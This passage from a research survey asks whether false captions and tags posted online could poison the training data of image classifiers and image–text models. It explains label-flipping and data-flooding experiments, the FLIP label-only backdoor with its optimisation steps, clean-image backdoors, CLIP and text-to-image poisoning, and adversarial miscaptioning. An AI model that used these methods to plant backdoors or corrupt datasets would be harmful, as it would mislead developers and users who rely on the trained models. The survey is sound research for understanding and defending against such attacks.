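Online shops give sellers a similar incentive. *Information Discovery in e-Commerce* (2024), a survey of research on shopping sites, explains that suppliers upload their own titles and pictures. Because the sites use titles for search and recommendations, retailers fill the titles with search terms. Researchers have developed software to shorten the resulting long titles, and some of this work also tries to correct inaccurate ones.

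Clothing1M's keyword rule keeps a picture only if its text matches a single class. The table applies the rule to five invented listings, each with a photograph of a vest.

| Seller's text | Classes named | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Quilted vest" | Vest | Kept, correct label |
| "Quilted vest, warm, new, ideal gift" | Vest | Kept, correct label |
| "Vest jacket hoodie dress, warm, new" | Vest, jacket, hoodie, dress | Discarded |
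| "Gilet, lovely over a dress" | Dress, if "gilet" is not on the keyword list | Kept, wrong label |
| "Summer dress" | Dress | Kept, wrong label |

A seller listing a vest has good reason to include the word "vest", even if the text also names many other garments. Someone who wants the vest to be mislabeled can leave the word out. The rule therefore removes most of the false text written for money but keeps the kind an attacker would write.

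Stuffing by other sellers can slightly help the attacker. Suppose a site has 1,000 pictures of vests. In 700 listings the text names only "vest", in 200 it adds other garments, and in 100 it names only "dress". The rule discards the 200 stuffed listings, although they include the right word, so the share of false labels among the vest pictures rises from 10% to 12.5%.

### Campaigns to spoil AI training

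Some people have published false text to make an automated system fail. In a 2016 campaign they called Operation Google, extremists tried to undermine a new Google tool for detecting racial and ethnic slurs. They replaced slurs in their comments with the names of technology companies, using "Skype" to refer to Jews, for example. According to JTA, they hoped that Google would end up censoring its own name, which did not happen. The campaign used no images, but it resembles false tagging because the participants used ordinary words with the wrong meaning and expected software to learn from them.

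Artists have a stronger grievance against systems trained on pictures. Patringenaru, writing for the University of California, reports that close to 80% of 203 visual artists surveyed had tried to keep their work out of AI training data. Their methods were mostly defensive. Two thirds had used Glaze, a tool that artists apply to their own pictures, 60% shared less work online, and 51% posted only low-resolution copies. The survey shows that many artists object to the scraping of their work, but it doesn't show that any of them wrote false captions.

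In an interview with Keegan (2023), in *Meet Nightshade*, Shawn Shan described an attack in which someone posts a picture of a cat and changes its alt text to "a picture of a dog". With enough such pictures, a model might start to associate dogs with cats. Shan, the lead student author on the paper about Nightshade, a tool that lets artists poison their own pictures, called this attack "very trivial" and "fairly easy to remove". People and many automated systems can detect the false caption, which is why Nightshade alters the picture itself.

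Shan's objection holds only if someone compares the pictures with their labels. The Clothing1M and WebVision teams did not do this for their training pictures, so the trivial version of the attack might have worked on those datasets.

The OECD's monitor of AI incidents includes an entry, *Artists Use Data Poisoning to Sabotage AI Image Generators* (2023), based on news coverage of artists' use of poisoning tools. The entry classifies the practice as a hazard, meaning that it could plausibly cause harm, because the reports described no actual harm. It is unclear whether any group has since published false captions on a scale that would affect a trained model.

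### Effects on trained models

Kennedy and colleagues measured how unchecked web labels affect a model. For each of 15 landmarks, they trained one set of classifiers on pictures that people had checked and another on raw Yahoo image search results. Average performance was about 10% lower when they used checked pictures for only the four landmarks that needed them most, and search results for the other 11, than when they used checked pictures for all 15. Part of that loss came from differences between web pictures and personal photographs, and nobody had planted the errors.

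A model trained on Instagram hashtags also proved useful in 2018, the year Heuritech found most brand hashtags polluted. This suggests large-scale training can work despite a good deal of commercial spam. It provides little evidence about a targeted attack, which would leave overall accuracy unchanged.

The stroller case shows that pictures with false text can take over a page of search results, but a search result is only a candidate for a training set. To demonstrate poisoning, someone would have to train a classifier on the affected results and find that it labeled ovens as strollers. A dataset builder would probably have searched for "baby stroller" instead, and Google had plenty of correctly described pictures for that search.

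## Experiments that corrupt the labels of image classifiers

Networks trained on large datasets tolerate many accidental label errors, but errors chosen by an attacker can do serious damage. Most of the experiments that show this damage give the attacker more access than someone who uploads pictures to a website has.

### Honest and random errors

Li and colleagues tested how much WebVision's wrong labels matter by comparing it with ILSVRC 2012, a hand-checked ImageNet dataset with the same 1,000 classes. They took equal numbers of pictures per class from each dataset, trained the same kind of network on each sample, and measured accuracy on WebVision's validation pictures. With 1.28 million training pictures, the WebVision model scored 55.11% and the ILSVRC model 52.58%, although about a third of WebVision's labels are wrong. The advantage disappeared with smaller samples, and at 128,000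 pictures the WebVision model did worse.

The test favoured WebVision, because the validation pictures came from the same crawl as its training pictures. When Li and colleagues used ILSVRC's validation pictures instead, a model trained on all of ILSVRC scored 56.79% and one trained on all of WebVision scored 47.55%. For a fairer comparison, they used a third collection of pictures, Caltech-256, and trained a new classifier on the features each network had already learned. The two networks scored 70.43% and 70.44%, so with enough pictures, labels from the web were about as useful as labels made by hand.

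Li and colleagues suspect that wrong labels do more harm when pictures are scarce. A model trained on a tenth of WebVision, about 244,000 pictures, reached 30.47% accuracy, while one trained on 320,000 ILSVRC pictures reached 39.65%. The difference in size probably explains only part of that gap. A rare class with a few hundred pictures may therefore be vulnerable to wrong labels even in a very large dataset.

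*Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* added label errors on purpose. The researchers replaced some of the hashtags on about a billion Instagram pictures with others drawn at random according to how common each one was. They trained a network on the result, then trained a simple classifier on its features and tested it on ImageNet. Replacing 10% of the hashtags, or some 200 million at roughly two per picture, lowered accuracy by less than 1%, and replacing 25% lowered it by about 2%.

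The damage grew at higher replacement rates. According to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), a review that covers the same experiment, replacing half of the hashtags lowered accuracy by between 7.31% and 14.29%, depending on the number of classes in the test. Even at that rate, a picture with two hashtags had a 75% chance of keeping at least one of them if the replacements were independent.

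The Instagram test also limited the harm that false hashtags could do. The researchers discarded the part of the network that predicts hashtags and trained the final classifier on ImageNet's checked labels. A false hashtag could harm the features, but it could not directly teach the final classifier a wrong name. Models trained on Clothing1M or WebVision often lack this protection because they learn their final classes from the web labels.

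### Why volume helps only against undirected errors

Random errors cancel out more reliably in large datasets, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose a dataset has $n$ correctly labelled pictures of a digit, and someone adds $\alpha n$ more pictures of it with labels drawn at random from $K$ classes. Every class gains about the same number of random labels, so the correct label keeps a lead of about $n$ over each wrong one. Chance makes that lead vary by roughly $\sqrt{2\alpha n/K}$. The lead divided by the chance variation is therefore

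$$\frac{n}{\sqrt{2\alpha n/K}}=\sqrt{\frac{nK}{2\alpha}},$$

which grows with the amount of data.

MNIST has about 6,000 training pictures of each digit. With 100 random labels for every clean one, the correct label outnumbers each wrong label by about 6,000, and chance variation in that margin is only about 350. With only ten clean pictures of each digit, the margin would be 10 and the chance variation about 14, so a wrong label could easily be more common than the correct one.

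The formula also implies that a dataset with five times as many random labels per clean label needs five times as many clean pictures to stay equally safe. Rolnick and colleagues found nearly this pattern on MNIST. To reach 90% accuracy, they needed about 2,000 clean pictures when each came with ten noisy labels, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty. Across their experiments, the number of clean pictures needed rose slightly faster than the number of noisy labels per clean label.

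*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* proves that, with unlimited data, certain networks trained on symmetric noise still reach the best possible accuracy as long as the noise rate is below $(K-1)/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. This limit is 90% for ten classes and 99.9% for 1,000. At the limit, the correct label is no more common than each wrong one.

None of this helps when the errors all favor the same wrong label. Adding 1,000 pictures of a 4 with random labels typically changes the lead of "4" over "9" by about 14, but labelling them all "9" reduces it by 1,000. Collecting more honestly labelled pictures still dilutes an attack of fixed size, but not an attack that grows in proportion to the dataset.

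### Early attacks on support vector machines

Before deep networks became the usual target, researchers studied label errors chosen by an attacker. Much of this work concerned support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. In the 2014 manuscript *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues studied which labels an attacker should flip to cause the most errors. (They are not the team that built Clothing1M.) An exact answer takes too long to compute, so they devised several approximate methods.

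In one test, flipping 20 of 200 training labels raised the error rate on new examples from 2.5% to 21.75% with the best attack method, compared with 5.875% when the labels were chosen at random. On five real datasets, using the attack methods to flip 20% of the labels pushed the error rate to almost 50%, no better than guessing, while random flips hardly reached 30%.

Each comparison used the same number of wrong labels, so these results show the value of choosing errors well. But Xiao, Biggio and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the learning method and the whole training set, and can flip any label in that set. They left attackers with limited knowledge to future work. They also used only 500 training examples from each of the real datasets, far fewer than a web crawl collects.

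### Dawson and Polikar's simulated labelers

The experiments of Dawson and Polikar more closely resemble labelling on the web because the false labels came from particular labelers, and each picture had only one labeler. The labelers were neural networks. Each learned from a small, separate set of correctly labelled pictures, then labelled pictures it had not seen. Honest labelers gave the class they predicted was most likely and made some natural mistakes, while adversarial labelers gave the class they ranked second.

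Dawson and Polikar tested two attacks on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. In data flooding, the number of honest labels stays fixed and a single adversary adds more and more false ones. In the multiple-adversaries attack, the total stays fixed and adversaries replace honest labelers.

| | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated labelers | 10 | 5 |
| Pictures each labeler learned from | 200 | 20,000 |
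| Errors by honest labelers | About 7.6% | About 9% |
| Flooding: honest labelers' labels in total | 9,000 | 80,000 |
| Flooding: adversary's labels | 0 to 49,000 | 0 to 424,000 |
| Flooding: adversary's largest share | 84.5% | 84.1% |
| Multiple adversaries: labels from each labeler | 5,800 | 100,000 |
| Multiple adversaries: number of adversaries | 0 to 9 | 0 to 4 |

Dawson and Polikar then trained classifiers on the resulting labels with three leading methods of noisy-label learning. DivideMix treats examples that the model fits poorly as probably mislabeled and ignores their labels. SEAL (self-evolution average label) trains a model repeatedly, each time replacing the labels with the average of its earlier predictions. PLC (progressive label correction) changes a label when the model confidently predicts a different one. They ran each experiment ten times on MNIST and five times on SVHN,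 and all three methods failed as the adversarial labels increased. Their own method, which uses the labelers' identities, stayed accurate under flooding but also failed when too many labelers were adversaries.

The paper plots accuracy as curves and does not state in its text where each method fails. Counting labels gives a rough idea of where to expect failure. On MNIST, the nine honest labelers supplied about 8,300 correct labels. If the adversary gave every picture of the same digit the same wrong label, it would need about 8,300 labels, or 48% of the total, to match them. The same calculation gives 48% for SVHN. In the other attack, the false labels would outnumber the correct ones at five adversaries out of ten on MNIST and three out of five on SVHN.

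The simulated adversary was less consistent than this, because its second choice varied from picture to picture. In one run, Dawson and Polikar counted 1,168 pictures that an adversary would have labeled correctly by mistake. But pictures that look alike probably get the same second choice, so the errors stay concentrated within each group of similar pictures.

In the largest attack on MNIST, the adversary supplied nearly six labels for every correct one from an honest labeler. The distribution of the false labels mattered as well as their number. If the 49,000 false labels had been spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, each wrong digit would have received about 5,400, and the correct label would still have been the most common. In theory, a network can tolerate symmetric noise at that rate.

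The failure of the three methods is unsurprising when most labels are false. Each method uses the model's own predictions to select which labels to treat as correct, and the predictions of a model trained mostly on false labels will tend to contradict the true ones. Dawson and Polikar mostly kept the default settings from the methods' published code, so careful tuning might delay the failure, but it is unlikely to prevent it.

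The results are less informative about small attacks. To supply 84.5% of a dataset that already had WebVision's 2.4 million pictures, an adversary would have to add about 13 million more, which is implausible. Flooding a narrow target is far more practical. If a rare kind of object had only 300 honestly labeled pictures, an adversary would need about 1,600 falsely labeled ones to reach the same ratio. But Dawson and Polikar spread their false labels over every class and measured overall accuracy, so they did not test an attack on a narrow target.

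### FLIP, a backdoor made only of labels

Most backdoor attacks alter both pictures and labels. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, showed that changing only the labels can be enough to plant a backdoor. In their attack, called FLIP, none of the training pictures contain the trigger. They had in mind a malicious worker on a labelling platform, who can supply labels but cannot alter the pictures.

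The main example uses the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10. The attacker wants the trained model to classify a truck as a deer whenever the picture has faint wavy stripes across it. FLIP finds suitable labels in three steps.

The attacker first builds an ordinary backdoored model, called the expert, for private use. The attacker adds striped copies of the 5,000 truck pictures to the training set, labels them "deer" and trains a network on the result. During training, the attacker repeatedly saves the network's parameters, the internal settings that training adjusts, along with the pictures used at each step. Jha and colleagues used 50 such experts so that the attack would not depend on chance variation in one training run.

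**Matching the trajectory.** The attacker now looks for labels that would push a model in the same direction as the expert, using only clean pictures. Starting from a saved set of parameters $\theta_k$, the attacker takes two separate training steps. One uses the expert's own pictures, including striped trucks, and leads to $\theta_{k+1}$. The other uses the same pictures without the stripes and with adjustable labels, and leads to $\phi_{k+1}$. The attacker then adjusts the labels to reduce

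$$\frac{\|\theta_{k+1}-\phi_{k+1}\|^2}{\|\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k\|^2},$$

the distance between the two end points relative to the length of the expert's step. At this stage, the labels are soft, meaning that a picture can be, say, 70% truck and 30% deer. The attacker repeats the process from many points in the experts' training.

A real label can name only one class, so the attacker scores each picture by how much more weight its soft label gives a wrong class than the right one. The attacker then flips only the labels with the highest scores.

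The victim trains a new model on the clean pictures with these labels. The table gives results for ResNet-32, a common network design, averaged over ten runs.

| Labels flipped | Share of training set | Striped trucks classified as deer | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1% | 92.38% |
| 150 | 0.3% | 12.4% | 92.26% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 54.9% | 92.09% |
| 500 | 1% | 87.2% | 91.73% |
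| 1,000 | 2% | 99.4% | 90.68% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 99.8% | 89.87% |

In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, a paper about auditing labels against this attack, Dey and Islam (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,500 flips and got 99.7%. They found that 1,297 of the flips were on trucks and that 1,209 of the new labels were "deer". About three quarters of the trucks kept their correct label, so FLIP did not need to mislabel most of them. Comparing the numbers of correct and false labels is a poor way to judge a backdoor, because the model can go on recognising ordinary trucks while it responds to the stripes.

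The attack's strength depends largely on which pictures are relabelled. When Jha and colleagues relabelled randomly chosen trucks as deer, they needed roughly ten times as many flips. The result also depends on the trigger and the data. With 1,500 flips, a trigger that changes only three pixels worked 29.9% of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, the striped trigger reached 57.0%, hardly more than it had with 500 flips. Jha and colleagues also report 99.9% for a trigger with a small patch in each corner. Dey and Islam got only 32.4%, but they used a patch in just one corner, so their result doesn't refute the original figure.

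An attacker can use FLIP without knowing the victim's exact network. Labels designed for ResNet-32 still worked 98% of the time on the larger ResNet-18. Knowledge of the training pictures matters more, and the attack weakened steadily as Jha and colleagues gave the attacker a smaller random part of the training set. This need for the training pictures is a serious obstacle for someone who has to publish false text before a crawl and cannot know what else the crawler will collect.

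### Backdoors that use what is already in the picture

In other label-only attacks, the trigger is something that ordinary pictures already contain. AI Singapore's *Clean-image Backdoor* describes a method that Kangjie Chen and colleagues published in 2023 for models that list several objects in a picture. The attacker searches the existing labels for a suitable combination of objects, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light, and changes the labels on pictures that contain all three. Whenever a picture contains that combination, the trained model makes the error the attacker chose, such as missing the traffic light, reporting a truck that isn't there, or labeling the car as a truck.

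This method relies on pictures having several labels, but Clothing1M and WebVision give each picture only one. Jha and colleagues point out that with single labels, the attack amounts to relabelling random pictures from one class as another. The method would be better suited to a dataset that keeps all of a picture's hashtags, but the attacker would still need to change the labels on other people's pictures.

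*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) applies the idea to single labels. It gives the example of a training set in which every picture taken on a cloudy day carries the attacker's label, so the model learns to associate clouds with that class. In the experiments, the researchers instead scored a small square in the bottom right corner of each picture against a random pattern, then relabelled the 5% of pictures with the highest scores.

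On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 network gave the attacker's class for 89.9% of new pictures that happened to have the feature, and for 48.2% of pictures that the researchers had slightly altered to give them the feature. A small vision transformer gave lower rates of 62.7% and 39.1%. When the researchers relabelled only 2% of the training pictures, the attack failed on most of the altered pictures but still had a high chance of success on pictures that naturally had the feature.

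*Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent method that searches for a better feature instead of using a random one. A generative network finds natural features that a model can easily tell apart from the rest of the data, so the backdoor needs very few false labels and lowers ordinary accuracy by less than 1%. The method worked on six datasets and five network designs.

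These attacks resemble the toy example of the black cats, because the attacker puts false labels on pictures that share a chosen visible feature. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* relabels every training picture that has the feature, and explains that any left with correct labels would weaken the backdoor. An attacker who can only add falsely tagged pictures can't remove those correct labels, and by that reasoning would do best with a feature that is rare in correctly labeled pictures. None of these experiments tested such an attacker.

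### What an outside tagger could repeat

Most of these attackers can change the labels of pictures already in the training set, which is more efficient than adding pictures, even when it doesn't matter which pictures they choose. In the toy dataset, flipping 500 labels would make "dog" as common as "cat" among the cat pictures, while an outsider would have to add 1,000 pictures to do the same.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What an outside tagger could do |
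|---|---|---|
| Flips against support vector machines | Any label, with full knowledge of the data | Cannot flip existing labels or see all the data |
| Data flooding | Labels on additional pictures | Add pictures too, but in far smaller proportions except against a narrow target |
| Multiple adversaries | The labels of up to nine labelers in ten | Displace honest pictures only where a crawler limits its results |
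| FLIP | Labels on the most useful pictures in the training set | Add unaltered pictures with false labels, with no known way to choose them |
| Label combinations | Labels on pictures that contain the combination | Add such pictures, if the dataset keeps several labels for each |
| Natural features | Labels on all pictures with the feature | Add such pictures, while the correctly labelled ones remain |

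Data flooding is the closest match to false tagging on the web, because it leaves the honest labels alone and adds false ones. Dawson and Polikar's adversary labelled a random selection of digits, whereas an uploader can choose the pictures and publish 300 of the same kind of object. A narrow attack should therefore take much less effort than flooding a whole dataset.

FLIP carries over least well to an attack by an outsider, who would need to add about 1,750 falsely labelled trucks to match the ratio of wrong to correct labels that FLIP achieved by relabelling 1,297. The attack's success also depends heavily on which pictures are mislabelled. An outsider could in principle optimise the labels of a private collection of pictures, but the method depends on how the false labels interact with the rest of the training set, which the outsider has not seen.

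FLIP is designed for an attacker who cannot alter the pictures, but uploaders can alter the pictures they publish. An uploader could add a trigger to a picture and give it a false tag, which is an ordinary backdoor attack. FLIP is therefore better evidence about hired labelers, or anyone else who can edit the text attached to other people's pictures, than about false tagging by uploaders.

The most relevant attack may be the simplest one, targeted poisoning without a trigger, in which a false tagger tries to get one style of jacket misclassified. Jha and colleagues, like Shafahi and colleagues, consider this easy for anyone who controls the labels. That leaves open how many pictures the attacker would have to add to a dataset that already has hundreds of honestly tagged ones.

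### The missing experiment on Clothing1M or WebVision

A direct test would add falsely labelled pictures to a private copy of one of the datasets, train a classifier on it, and measure whether the classifier makes the intended mistake. Researchers would need to vary the number of false pictures and compare their effect with that of an equal number of randomly mislabelled ones. They should also try both ordinary training and methods such as DivideMix.

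The lack of correct labels kept Dawson and Polikar from using these datasets, but it doesn't prevent researchers from adding pictures, because they only need to know what the added pictures show. For Clothing1M, they could take these pictures from the clean subset, which contains about 3,300 vests if vests are as common there as in the other checked pictures. That would be enough to test an attack on one style of vest, but an attack on the whole class would need 13,000 to make "dress" as common a label as "vest".

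An experiment on WebVision could use hand-checked pictures from ILSVRC, which has the same classes and up to 1,300 pictures for each. But Li and colleagues found that pictures from the two datasets differ in style, so a network might learn the false label only for pictures that look like ILSVRC's. Newly collected Flickr photographs that people had checked would be safer.

Measuring success would also require new test pictures. WebVision's validation and test sets each have 50 pictures per class, so a variety that makes up a twentieth of its class would have only about five pictures across both sets. If the model got all five wrong, its accuracy over the 100,000 pictures would fall by 0.005 percentage points. Clothing1M's test set averages about 750 pictures per class, so it would have about 38 pictures of such a variety, enough to detect a large effect but not a small one.

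Such an experiment would start with the false pictures already in the dataset. To test the whole attack, researchers would also have to measure how many false texts pass the keyword rule or appear in the search results. They could apply the keyword rule to invented listings offline. For WebVision, they could build a private search index from the titles, descriptions and tags that Li and colleagues saved, add false entries, and count how many a crawler would collect. This would avoid putting false text on a public site, although it would not reproduce the ranking that Flickr or Google used in 2017.

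## Experiments that put false captions into image–text training

Experiments on image–text models, which learn from pictures paired with captions, have come closer to testing false descriptions. In most of them, the attacker adds false pairs to a dataset without changing the honest ones, which is all an outsider can do.

### How training matches pictures with captions

CLIP, the best-known image–text model, has two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for a caption. Contrastive training adjusts both networks until a picture and its own caption have similar embeddings.

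Each training step uses a batch of $N$ pairs and compares every picture with every caption, which gives $N$ matching combinations and $N^2-N$ mismatched ones. If $s_{ij}$ is the scaled similarity of picture $i$ and caption $j$, the loss for picture $i$ is

$$\ell_i=-\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}}}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the picture's own caption among the $N$ captions in the batch. A second loss measures how poorly the model matches each caption to its picture, and training lowers the average of the two losses.

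In a hypothetical batch of four image–text pairs, someone has captioned a photograph of a cat "a dog on a beach". The model already recognizes all the subjects in the batch fairly well. It scores a true match 3 and any other pairing 0.

| Photograph | "A dog on a beach" | "A red bus" | "A bowl of soup" | "A stone bridge" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Bus | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
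| Soup | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Bridge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.14 |

The model matches the bus photograph to its own caption with 87% probability and the cat photograph to the dog caption with 25% probability, so the false pair has ten times the loss of the correct one. Training can lower that loss by moving the cat photograph's embedding towards words about dogs.

To classify a new picture, a developer compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest phrase. The developer can choose the classes after training, so a false caption acts as a false label for any class that someone can put into words, such as a breed of dog, a brand or a person's name.

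Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, note that the model can also lower the loss by moving the caption's embedding towards the cat picture's, leaving the picture's embedding where it is. This doesn't help an attacker who wants the picture misclassified. Carlini and Terzis therefore pair the picture with many different captions about the wrong class, because moving one picture's embedding is then simpler than moving every caption's.

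### One chosen picture

Carlini and Terzis ran the first poisoning experiments on models trained on image–text pairs and published them at a conference in 2022. For each trial, they picked a random picture and a random wrong class from ImageNet's 1,000. They found captions by searching the training data for the class name. For "basketball", the search returned captions about players attempting a dunk but also one about a hoop with no net on the side of a house, and the attack worked despite such poor matches. Their other source was the 80 stock phrases that CLIP uses for classification, such as "a photo of a basketball". *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025), which proposes a more robust training method, still assumes that the attacker gets captions in one of these two ways.

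"Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning" describes CLIP models trained on Conceptual Captions, a dataset of three million captioned pictures from the web, with between 1 and 512 false image–caption pairs added. With three false pairs, the model assigned the attacker's class to the target picture 40% of the time. In a set of 15 million pairs from YFCC, a collection of Flickr material, 15 false pairs worked 20% of the time. Ordinary accuracy did not fall significantly in any of the poisoned models.

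Carlini and Terzis needed more pairs to plant a backdoor. They put a small checkerboard patch, covering less than 1% of the area, on 300 different pictures and gave them captions for the attacker's class. The model then assigned that class to about half of new pictures with the patch. The number of patched pictures mattered more than their share of the data. With 300 patched pictures, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 pairs or three million. With 75, it weakened only once the dataset exceeded a million pairs.

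Three false pairs can be enough to make a model misclassify one picture because almost nothing in the rest of the training data counteracts them. The chosen picture came from outside the original training data, so it had no correct caption there, and the model could only generalise from similar pictures. The false pairs also contained the same picture used in the test. Training went through the dataset 30 times, so the model was trained on that picture 90 times, always with a caption for the wrong class. A large network can memorise an exception like this without changing its answers for anything else.

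These results do not apply to attacks on a whole class of pictures. If an attacker wants the model to call cats dogs, the test pictures will show cats the model has never seen, and thousands of honest captions will describe other cats correctly. Three false captions about one cat would hardly affect how the model labels the others. Carlini and Terzis did not test such an attack with plain false captions, so their figure of 0.0001% applies only to attacks on a single picture that the attacker already has. The attack on a copy of a 400-million-pair dataset also targeted individual pictures the attacker already had.

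### From one picture to a class

Yang, He and colleagues (2022) tried both kinds of target in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*. They took a trained CLIP model, trained it further on smaller datasets that contained false pairs, and then used it as an image search engine. In one dataset they paired captions about sheep with pictures of aeroplanes, and in another they paired captions about boats with pictures of dogs.

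| Target | False pairs | Share of data | Wrong picture ranked first | Wrong picture in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep captions to one aeroplane picture | 125 | 0.08% | 32.0% | 96.8% |
| Sheep captions to any aeroplane | 125 | 0.08% | 28.0% | 93.6% |
| Boat captions to one dog picture | 1,420 | 0.24% | Not given here | 78.4% |
| Boat captions to any dog | 1,420 | 0.24% | 1.2% | 51.6% |

The searches for aeroplanes and dogs in general used test pictures that were new to the model, so the false pairs had changed its response to a class and not just to one picture. For comparison, randomly chosen captions brought up an aeroplane in the top ten 20% of the time and a dog 11.6% of the time. But the model still largely matched captions to their true meaning. Most sheep captions still brought up something other than an aeroplane first, and boat captions almost never brought up a dog first.

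The poisoning rate of 0.08% also makes the sheep attack look smaller than it was. Every published score for it is a multiple of 1/125, which suggests that the test half of the labelled data had 125 captions about sheep. The other half was used for training, so the training data probably had as many genuine labelled sheep pairs as false ones, 125 of each, although the unlabelled training data may have included more sheep. The result therefore fits the earlier counts of false and genuine labels.

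Pictures of people were the hardest to attach to the wrong captions. Yang and colleagues found that many pictures labelled as something else, such as a chair, also showed people, so the model had far more unaltered pairs showing people than the labels indicated.

One of their tests used a keyword rule similar to Clothing1M's. Visual Genome, a large captioned dataset, has no class labels, so they counted a picture as a sheep if its text contained "sheep", "lamb" or "goat". They poisoned a model on Visual Genome and tested it on the other dataset, where an aeroplane appeared in the top five results for 88% of sheep captions. Crude keyword matching was enough to choose the pairs, and the attack also worked on pictures from a different source.

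### More careful captions

Later attackers improved the wording of the false captions. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) observed in *ToxicTextCLIP* that a caption borrowed from the wrong class often mentions a background that has little to do with that class, which weakens the attack. Their method removes the class words from each candidate caption, checks how well the remaining background fits the class, and keeps the captions that fit best. Good captions are scarce, so a second program then writes variations. In a collection of a million captions, more than half of ImageNet's classes had too few for an attack that needs 30.

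In one experiment, researchers chose 24 pictures, gave each one 35 false captions and trained CLIP models from scratch on a million image–text pairs. The attack worked on 23 of the 24 pictures (95.83%), compared with 15 for the method of Yang and colleagues. Three training or repair methods meant to resist poisoning reduced the success rate only to between 64% and 75%.

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the most recent comparison, tested 19 attacks on image–text models and on models that answer questions about pictures. Its filter removed 91% of the ToxicTextCLIP captions, but the attack still succeeded 94% of the time, about as often as with no filter. In a separate test that removed every false caption, the success rate fell to 1.55%. If each picture had 35 false captions, as in the original experiment, a filter that catches 91% would leave about three, the number that worked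 40% of the time for Carlini and Terzis.

These results show that single-picture attacks still work against the defences of 2026, but they don't show how well the attacks would work on the largest commercial models. Yao and colleagues trained on a million image–text pairs, while the original CLIP was trained on 400 million.

### Text-to-image models

A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion draws a picture from a text prompt. False captions in its training data can spoil what it draws for a particular word. Shawn Shan called the simple version of this attack trivial, but Shan, Ding and colleagues measured it in *Nightshade* (2023). They also tested an optimised version, which keeps the caption true and alters the picture's features, much as Shafahi and colleagues did.

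| Attack | Model | False or altered pairs per concept | Failed drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mismatch | New model trained on 1 million pairs | 500 | 77% |
| Plain mismatch | New model trained on 1 million pairs | 1,000 | 92% |
| Plain mismatch | Existing models updated with 100,000 pairs | 750 | 85% |
| Plain mismatch | Existing models updated with 100,000 pairs | 1,000 | Over 90% |
| Optimised pictures | Both kinds | 50 | 70–80% |
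| Optimised pictures | Both kinds | 200 | Over 84% |

Only the plain version uses a false description. The optimised version needs far fewer pictures, but its text is accurate, so the figure of 50 does not show how many false captions an attacker would need.

Even the plain attack seems to need fewer false pairs than honest ones. The new model had an average of 2,260 honest pairs for each concept, and 500 false pairs were about a fifth as many. But Shan and colleagues counted a drawing as failed if software recognised anything other than the requested concept. Damaging a concept in this way is easier than replacing it with a chosen one, since a prompt for a dog that produced a garbled shape instead of a cat could still count as a success for the attacker.

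The existing models had seen an average of 986,000 clean pairs for each concept, yet 750 false ones were enough to corrupt it, largely because the models were updated on only 100,000 new pairs. If those had the same mix as the earlier data, they would have included only about 160 clean pairs for a typical concept, and the false ones would have outnumbered them by more than four to one. When a developer keeps updating a model on fresh web data, an attacker's false pairs compete with far fewer clean ones than they would in the full dataset.

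Shan and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to what they call concept sparsity. In LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of 600 million pairs, only about 0.1% of captions mention a dog, and 92% of nouns appear in fewer than 0.04%. An attacker therefore has to compete only with the pairs that use the targeted word. They confirmed that rarer concepts are easier to attack, and found that the number of optimised pictures needed stays at about 2% of the unpoisoned data as that data grows.

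### Captions written by machines

Developers of text-to-image models have largely stopped relying on captions from the web, mainly because the captions are poor. They generate new ones with a vision-language model, a program that describes pictures in words. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) reviews the documentation of 13 such text-to-image models. For three of them, the documentation did not give the source of the captions. Of the other ten, all eight released since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023 used machine-written captions.

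Replacing web captions with ones written by a captioning model defeats plain false descriptions. If someone uploads a picture of a statue with the caption "a cat", the model writes "a statue" instead. This works only for pictures whose web captions the developer discards.

Wu and colleagues then looked for a way to make the captioning model write the false caption itself. Their attacker starts with a picture of a statue, $x_r$, and one of a cat, $x_t$, and searches for a small change $\delta$ that minimises

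$$\text{Dist}\big(\phi(x_r+\delta),\,\phi(x_t)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\delta|<\epsilon,$$

where $\phi$ stands for the features that the captioning model extracts from a picture and Dist for the distance between them. The limit $\epsilon$ keeps any change to a pixel below 16 steps on a scale of 255. To a person the result still looks like a statue, but the captioning model describes a cat, and a text-to-image model trained on the pair learns to draw statues when a user asks for a cat.

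The researchers tried this on three public captioning models, which gave the intended false caption to 71–73% of the altered pictures in one dataset and 89–93% in the other. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 12,500 image–caption pairs, including 125 successfully miscaptioned pictures for each of 25 concepts. The resulting model failed on 88–98% of the images it generated for those concepts, compared with about 9% for a clean model. With 25 miscaptioned pictures per concept, it failed on 58%. The altered pictures usually did slightly more damage than ordinary pictures with the same kind of false caption, perhaps because they produced a higher loss in training.

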